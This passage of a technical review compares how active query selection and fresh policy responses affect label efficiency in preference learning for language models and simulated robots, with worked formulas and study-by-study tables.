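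That is good evidence that it matters which prompts get real labels, at least within this system. It doesn't measure the full effect of selection, because both arms still actively chose their response pairs. Random routing also gives synthetic labels to prompts on which the networks disagree, and those labels are probably less reliable. Even under AERO's routing, synthetic labels matched the labeller only 76.4% of the time. AERO's advantage might come as much from keeping bad synthetic labels out of training as from learning more from the real ones.

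Another test suggests that synthetic labels remove the need for much of the labelling. Singhal and colleagues replaced the moving cut with a fixed share of prompts, chosen for the highest vote entropy. A run that labelled 15% of prompts finished with a win rate of 66.2% after 10,400 labels, while one that labelled 65% finished at 66.8% after 39,800. These are single runs with the labelling model as judge, but if the result holds, the extra 29,400 labels added almost nothing to the win rate, and AERO's automatic cut would be using far more labels than it needs.

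### The computing cost of selection

Active selection takes longer than random selection because it requires generating and scoring extra candidates that are never labeled. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating with the two-stage rule, 20.2 times the 9 seconds with random selection. A hundred cycles would take about five hours instead of 15 minutes.

AERO's overhead was much smaller. Three runs on the 1-billion-parameter policy took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO, even though AERO generated ten times as many responses. The reward networks share most of their computation, so adding more takes little extra compute. *ActiveDPO* needs a gradient for every candidate pair, so it makes 3,000 gradient comparisons to get 50 labels.

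Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on who or what provides the labels. In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, AERO used about 110,000 fewer labels than online DPO and 93 more GPU-hours, or one extra GPU-hour for every 1,200 labels saved. That is a very good trade if people provide the labels. If a reward model provides them, labelling every candidate could take less compute than deciding which ones to label. And when the active rule does worse than random selection, as it often did in Oh and colleagues' experiments, the extra compute isn't justified however expensive the labels are.

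### Why the results disagree

The acquisition rule explains much of the disagreement. Two other groups reran the wide-margin rule alongside their own methods. Liu and colleagues found that it needed far fewer labels than online DPO with a 1-billion-parameter policy, but had almost no advantage at 6.9 billion. In the *ActiveDPO* experiments, it did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Each group found that its own rule beat random selection in the same setting, so the failure that Oh and colleagues observed is mainly evidence against selecting wide margins. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because each group had more reason to tune its own rule carefully.

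Label budget helps explain why the wide-margin rule in particular underperforms. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels. On Llama-2-7B, the rule was ahead after the first round but later fell behind, which *ActiveDPO* attributes to the policy already ranking the wide-margin pairs correctly. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, the policy trained with the rule again learned quickly at first and then fell behind online DPO. Budget can't explain the whole disagreement, because SEA and AERO kept their advantage through tens of thousands of labels.

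Whether a rule chooses prompts or pairs seems to matter less. Selecting for narrow margins helped Yang and colleagues with both, SEA gains from choosing pairs alone, and AERO's control shows a benefit from choosing prompts. But the entropy stage of the two-stage rule may be a weak point. It sums the log probabilities of all the words in a response, so a prompt that calls for a long answer tends to score higher than one that calls for a short answer, even if the policy is no less certain about it. Entropy alone gave Muldrew and colleagues little benefit over random prompts, and with a larger budget it could skew the mix of topics for many more rounds.

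Synthetic labels make the main reported savings of SEA and AERO larger than selection alone would. But synthetic labels don't account for all of the savings, since SEA without them still beat online DPO, and AERO beat random routing with synthetic labels. Both tests used 1-billion-parameter policies, and nobody has shown how much selection contributes to the 4-point lead on Llama-3-8B.

The judge is harder to rule out as an explanation. The positive results for SEA, AERO, narrow margins and gradients come mostly from reward models that give the same answer every time. SEA also came out ahead with GPT-4o-mini, whose answers are less consistent, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on a perfectly consistent labeller. Random selection won every time with the GPT-5 judges, but those experiments tested only the wide-margin rule.

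No experiment in this group collected new human labels. People disagree with one another much more often than these judges contradict themselves, and this disagreement could hurt each rule differently. On a wide-margin pair that the policy ranks correctly, a mistaken label gets a weight near 1 and pushes the policy hard in the wrong direction. On a narrow-margin pair the push is half as strong, but people are more likely to make the mistake if the two responses really are close in quality.

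## Experiments that vary both factors

The AERO experiments and those by Oh and colleagues varied the selection rule but always used current responses, while Tang and colleagues varied the responses without using a selection rule. Comparing the effect of selection in one study with the effect of freshness in another would also reflect differences in models, tasks and judges. A few studies avoid this problem by varying both factors within one system. Most of them train simulated robots and use short clips of behaviour instead of written responses.

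### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested both factors in 2017. Their full method drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it sent to the labeller, and chose the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the labels were for clips from an untrained policy. The rest were for clips from the policy as it learned, and the labelling rate had fallen to half its initial value after 2 million frames.

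They then removed parts of the method one at a time. One version chose pairs at random but kept the three reward models. Another collected all its labels at the beginning of training. A program labeled the pairs, always picking the clip with the higher true reward. Each version had 700 labels and five runs per robotics task. For each Atari game, it had 5,500 labels (5,000 when they were all collected at the beginning) and three runs.

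Collecting every label at the beginning led to poor performance and sometimes to bizarre behaviour. In the game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played the same volley endlessly, because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Clips of an untrained player probably show many missed balls and few winning shots, which would explain why the model captured the penalty for losing points but not the reward for scoring.

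Choosing queries at random instead of by disagreement had no such consistent effect, and it improved performance on some tasks. The results are shown as learning curves without printed scores, so they don't give a ratio between the two effects.

The contrast is probably larger than it would be for a language model. The old clips came from a policy with random weights, which could not do the task, whereas a language model can already write reasonable responses before RLHF begins. The policy also kept producing new behaviour in every version of the experiment, so only the age of the labels varied.

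In *LEMUR*, a later robotics study, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained policies to balance the preferences of several simulated teachers, each with its own reward model. On a running robot, they compared random queries with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger. Choosing by entropy gave a modest gain over five runs. Clip length mattered more, and 50-step clips eventually produced better policies than 35-step or 1-step clips.

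LEMUR collects labels throughout training, but every clip comes from a buffer that an exploring policy filled before training began, so both of its arms belong in the row for old responses. Its simulated teachers also made no mistakes by default, so an entropy rule avoids its usual problem of selecting pairs that get nearly random answers.

### Recent behaviour against uncertain behaviour

Many robotics methods store past behaviour in a *replay buffer* and draw their queries from it. A selection rule can then choose clips that the current policy would no longer produce. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this matters, using PEBBLE, a popular method.

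Their simplest task was to move a point across a square to a goal, with only eight labels. They compared choosing clips at random from the whole buffer, by disagreement from the whole buffer, and at random from the latest behaviour. The last method worked best. It also clearly beat disagreement-based selection from the whole buffer on three walking and running tasks. The whole buffer was not very old, since it held about 100 trajectories, compared with 10 in the recent set.

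In this comparison, fresh clips used without selection worked better than selected clips that were not fresh. Hu and colleagues also calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the queried clips, and found that the likelihoods were low for clips chosen by disagreement. Reward models tend to disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, and some of that behaviour is clumsy movement that the policy has already abandoned. Labelling that movement can improve the reward model without improving the policy.

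They support this with a bound on how well the learning algorithm can estimate the value of the current policy's actions. If the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour is $\epsilon$, the error in the estimated value is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much future rewards count and $\alpha$ is the algorithm's own estimation error. At their setting of $\gamma=0.99$, the first term is $100\epsilon$. Reward errors on behaviour that the policy never produces don't enter the bound. However, the bound concerns only the evaluation of the current policy, and it gives no help in finding a better behaviour that the policy has not tried.

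Another test varied only freshness. Hu and colleagues' full method takes all its queries at random from recent behaviour, and performance declined when they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer instead. The full method averaged 803 on a walking task with 100 labels, compared with PEBBLE's 389, but that difference doesn't measure freshness alone because the method had other advantages over PEBBLE, including extra training examples cut from each labelled clip.

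Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, combined recent behaviour with active selection. Their method chooses queries in three steps:

1. It favours trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce.
2. It pairs clips from those trajectories, discards the pairs on which all three reward models pick the same winner, and keeps those with the widest range of predictions.
3. It groups similar pairs and sends one from each group to the labeller.

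The first step measures freshness by likelihood instead of age. If $O(\tau)$ is the log probability of the actions in trajectory $\tau$ under the current policy, the chance of drawing that trajectory is proportional to

$$\max\left(0,\frac{O(\tau)-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $O$ across the buffer. Suppose four trajectories have log probabilities of −100, −120, −150 and −190, with a mean of −140. The method draws the first two-thirds of the time, the second one-third of the time, and the others never. An old trajectory can still qualify if the policy would behave the same way today.

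Feng and colleagues removed each step in turn and found that all three contributed. They describe the combination as synergetic, meaning that the steps together help more than the sum of their separate effects. But removing one step at a time can't show this for freshness and selection, because no version tested lacks both.

The grouping step also sends fewer queries per session, so DUO spreads the same labelling budget over more of training, and its later labels describe a more advanced policy. When Feng and colleagues gave the competing methods a similarly long labelling period on a four-legged walking task, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. A selection rule can therefore gain some of its advantage from fresher labels.

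Feng and colleagues also compared DUO with Hu and colleagues' method, which gives a rough test of adding selection to fresh behaviour. DUO did better on two of three locomotion tasks and slightly worse on the third. But when the simulated teacher sometimes gave the wrong answer, DUO fell slightly behind on the four-legged task. Mistaken labels may do more harm when a selection rule concentrates labelling on uncertain pairs. The two methods also differ in other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of selection.

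### Training an evaluator on a small budget

*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested both factors on a language model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on a small set of human-written answers, generated four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. A GPT model scored a small share of the responses from 0 to 5, and a second Llama 2 model, trained on those scores as an evaluator, scored the rest. The best and worst responses to each prompt became a DPO pair.

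To vary freshness, they compared an evaluator trained on scores of the policy's own responses with one trained on scores of the original human-written answers. To vary selection, they compared a random sample of the policy's responses with a *coreset*, a sample chosen to leave no candidate far from a selected one. The rule tries to find the set $S$ that minimises

$$\max_i\min_{j\in S}\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|,$$

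where $f$ is the model's internal representation of a candidate. If four candidates lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and the budget allows two, the best choice is 1 and 10, which leaves nothing more than 1 away. A random pair would miss the candidate at 10 half the time. The rule considers only variety and ignores the evaluator's uncertainty.

The table shows the change from the starting policy in percentage points, with standard deviations over nine runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and in one of the two versions the model first sees five solved examples.

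| Scored responses | Scores bought | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | About 3,000 | +0.84 ± 0.5 | +0.02 ± 0.2 | +0.66 ± 0.2 |
| Current policy, random | 1,700 | +1.18 ± 0.57 | +1.00 ± 0.25 | +0.10 ± 0.81 |
| Current policy, coreset of prompts | 1,700 | +1.33 ± 0.56 | +1.26 ± 0.55 | +0.54 ± 0.53 |

With random selection, switching to the current policy's responses raised scores by 0.34 and 0.98 points on the first two tests and lowered the score on the third by 0.56. Adding the coreset raised the three scores by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Only the 0.98-point gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

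Even that gain could come from the amount of training data rather than freshness. Most of the human-written answers received high scores, so Chen and colleagues kept only 200 of them for training to give each score equal weight. The evaluator trained on current responses had many more examples. When they trained both evaluators on 200 examples, the results on a set of hard reasoning problems depended on whether the policy reasoned step by step or answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, the policy gained 0.17 points when the evaluator was trained on human-written answers and lost 0.17 when it was trained on current responses. With direct answers, the policy lost 5.71 points using human-written answers and gained 1.27 using current responses.

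The coreset's advantage also varied with the budget and the benchmark. With 1,200 scores, random selection raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.42 points, more than either version of the coreset rule. With 4,800 scores, all three methods were within 0.13 points of one another. On MMLU with examples, at least one version of the coreset rule beat random selection at every budget. But MMLU tests knowledge, so it is an indirect measure of how well a policy satisfies preferences, and the starting policy won only 3.15% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

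### Four algorithms from offline to active

The experiment by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind is much larger. They began with a supervised fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects.

A reward model simulated the human labeller. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the policy, and was trained on real human judgements. For each pair, it scored both responses, converted the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and drew the winner at random with that probability. The same reward model also evaluated the trained policies, so the evaluation was not independent of the training labels. It computed the win rate against the starting policy by averaging its preference probabilities over the evaluation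 prompts, which avoids the extra noise of counting each comparison as a win or a loss.

They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the labeller | How the models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random samples | The reward model trains first, then the policy |
| Periodic | Policy renewed every 400 batches | Two random samples | Both retrain from their starting weights on all labels so far |
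| Online | Latest policy | Two of 16 samples, at random | Both change a little after every batch |
| Information-directed | Latest policy | The pair of 16 samples with the most disagreement | As in online, with an ensemble added |

Each batch has 64 prompts, so the periodic algorithm renews its responses after every 25,600 labels, or about eight times over the full set of prompts. It otherwise follows the offline procedure closely, so comparing the two is the cleanest test of freshness in the experiment, and periodic training did better. The two are the same until the first renewal, so periodic training can't show any benefit within the first 25,600 labels.

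The step from periodic to online changes much more. The online algorithm renews the responses after every batch and updates both models incrementally. The offline and periodic policies learn from random pairs of their own responses, while the online policy also learns from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest among 16. After each labelled batch, the online policy trains on a second batch of prompts that needs no labels.

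The online algorithm also has the affirmative nudge. For a response $Y$ compared with $Y'$, the basic signal is $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $Y$ wins. A positive signal makes $Y$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The nudge adds a small constant $\epsilon$:

$$p(Y\succ Y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon.$$

If $p=0.7$, the two responses would normally receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, these become +0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes the better response up more strongly than it pushes the worse one down. Without $\epsilon$, the researchers could avoid a collapse only by slowing the policy's learning or going back to an earlier version, and both gave worse results. So the gain from online training depends on this change to the algorithm as well as on fresher responses.

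The last step, from online to information-directed, comes close to isolating the effect of selection. Both algorithms draw 16 responses from the latest policy, and they differ mainly in which of the 120 possible pairs they choose for labeling. The information-directed algorithm measures disagreement by the variance in the predictions of 100 reward heads, small networks that share one language model. Each head combines a random network that never changes with one that learns from the labels. The learned networks can correct for the random ones where labels are plentiful, so the heads' predictions differ most where labels are scarce.

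In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples of how the rule works, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was two ways of saying "positive", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "neutral". Random selection would often produce the first kind of pair. If 14 of 16 responses were "positive" and two were "neutral", only 28 of the 120 possible pairs would contain different answers, so 77% of random queries would compare two versions of the same answer.

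These examples were produced before the heads had learned from any labels. Their disagreement came from the random networks, so the rule mainly selected responses that the model represented differently. A simple diversity rule might therefore provide some of the same benefit early in training, although later in training the disagreement also depends on which differences the heads have already learned from labels.

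Two smaller differences remain between these algorithms. First, the information-directed version has a larger reward network. Second, the labelled pair also goes into the policy's next update, so choosing a more varied pair could help the policy directly as well as through the reward model. A control could label the high-variance pair but update the policy on a random one.

All three algorithms that generated fresh responses did much better than offline training, and the information-directed one improved especially strongly. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains in data efficiency. They plot the win rates but don't list the values, so the exact size of each gain is unavailable. Still, the added gain from the information-directed algorithm is strong evidence that selection can help a large policy that already writes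 fresh responses, at least with a simulated labeller.

### Turning win rates into label savings

Asghari and colleagues' headline result is a saving in labels of more than ten times. Label savings can look much larger than the corresponding gaps in win rate because performance usually improves slowly as labels accumulate. They fitted their results with the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

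where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ controls how quickly it rises. Multiplying the labels by $k$ multiplies the remaining distance to 100% by $k^{-b}$.

Take $b=0.1$ as an illustration. At a win rate of 70%, the remaining distance is 30 points. Doubling the labels multiplies it by $2^{-0.1}=0.93$, which leaves 28 points and a win rate of 72%. Reversing the calculation shows how many times more labels a method needs to rise from $w_1$ to $w_2$:

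$$k=\left(\frac{1-w_1}{1-w_2}\right)^{1/b}.$$

The same gap can therefore correspond to very different savings. These invented cases all start from 70%:

| Value of $b$ | Win rate after doubling the labels | Win rate with ten times the labels | Labels needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71.0% | 73.3% | 38 times as many |
| 0.1 | 72.0% | 76.2% | 6.2 times as many |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 81.1% | 2.5 times as many |

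In all three rows, the method scores 75% when its baseline scores 70%, but the reported saving ranges from 2.5 to 38 times. The reported saving is larger when the baseline's curve is flatter. On Muldrew and colleagues' film reviews, random selection was still improving quickly, so a 5-point lead gave a saving of only about a third.

Flat curves also magnify errors in the win rate. With $b=0.1$, mistaking a win rate of 70% for 71% changes the estimated number of labels by about 40%. It therefore helps to look at the gap in win rate as well as the saving in labels. The saving matters most to a team that pays for labels and has a target to reach, while the gap better indicates how different the finished policies would seem to users.

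The thousandfold figure comes from extending two fitted curves. Asghari and colleagues project that their active method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion, which is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels behind their offline result. The projected saving grows because the active curve rises faster. If the exponents are $b_A$ for active and $b_O$ for offline, the saving grows in proportion to

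$$n^{\,b_A/b_O-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels used by the active method. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold saving at 1 million implies that $b_A$ is roughly twice $b_O$.

Small errors in these exponents greatly change the estimated number of labels needed. Suppose offline training reaches a 70% win rate with 200,000 labels and the target is 85%. Reaching the target would take $2^{1/b}$ times as many labels, which is about 1,000 times if $b=0.1$, 2,200 times if $b=0.09$ and 550 times if $b=0.11$. The fitted form also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If offline training levelled off below 85% because its labels described only the starting policy's responses, no number of labels would be enough, and a label saving would no longer be a meaningful measure.

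Fresh labels, incremental updates and the nudge account for part of both the tenfold and the thousandfold figures. For a given win rate, the savings from successive steps multiply. In a hypothetical example, offline training might need 200,000 labels, online training 50,000 and information-directed training 20,000. Going online would then reduce the labels needed by a factor of 4 and selection by a further factor of 2.5, for a tenfold saving overall. Applying this calculation to the actual curves would estimate selection's contribution much better than the headline figure does.

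### The missing cells

None of these studies has all four combinations of old or current responses with random or active selection:

| Study | Old, random | Old, active | Current, random | Current, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Approximately | – | Yes | Yes |
| Adikari and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Feng and colleagues | – | Yes | Approximately | Yes |
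| Chen and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

Two entries need qualification. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the beginning, their reward models had little or no training to guide the selection of queries, so it was probably close to random. When Feng and colleagues removed the uncertainty step, their method still grouped similar queries, so selection was not fully random.

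Among the robotics studies, Hu and colleagues' navigation task comes closest to a complete design, lacking only a run that selects queries from recent behaviour by disagreement. That run would show whether disagreement is a poor way to choose queries in general or fails mainly when the buffer contains behaviour the policy has abandoned. DUO's results favour the second explanation, but DUO uses a different measure of disagreement and adds the grouping step.

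Neither language-model study includes active selection from old responses, so a team with an archive can't use them to estimate how much it would gain by carefully choosing which responses to label.

Adding one algorithm to Asghari and colleagues' setup would fill this gap. It would match the offline algorithm, except that the starting policy would write 16 responses to each prompt and the ensemble would choose the pair with the greatest variance. Comparing the gain from selection in that run with the gain from selection in the online run would give an estimate of the missing interaction.
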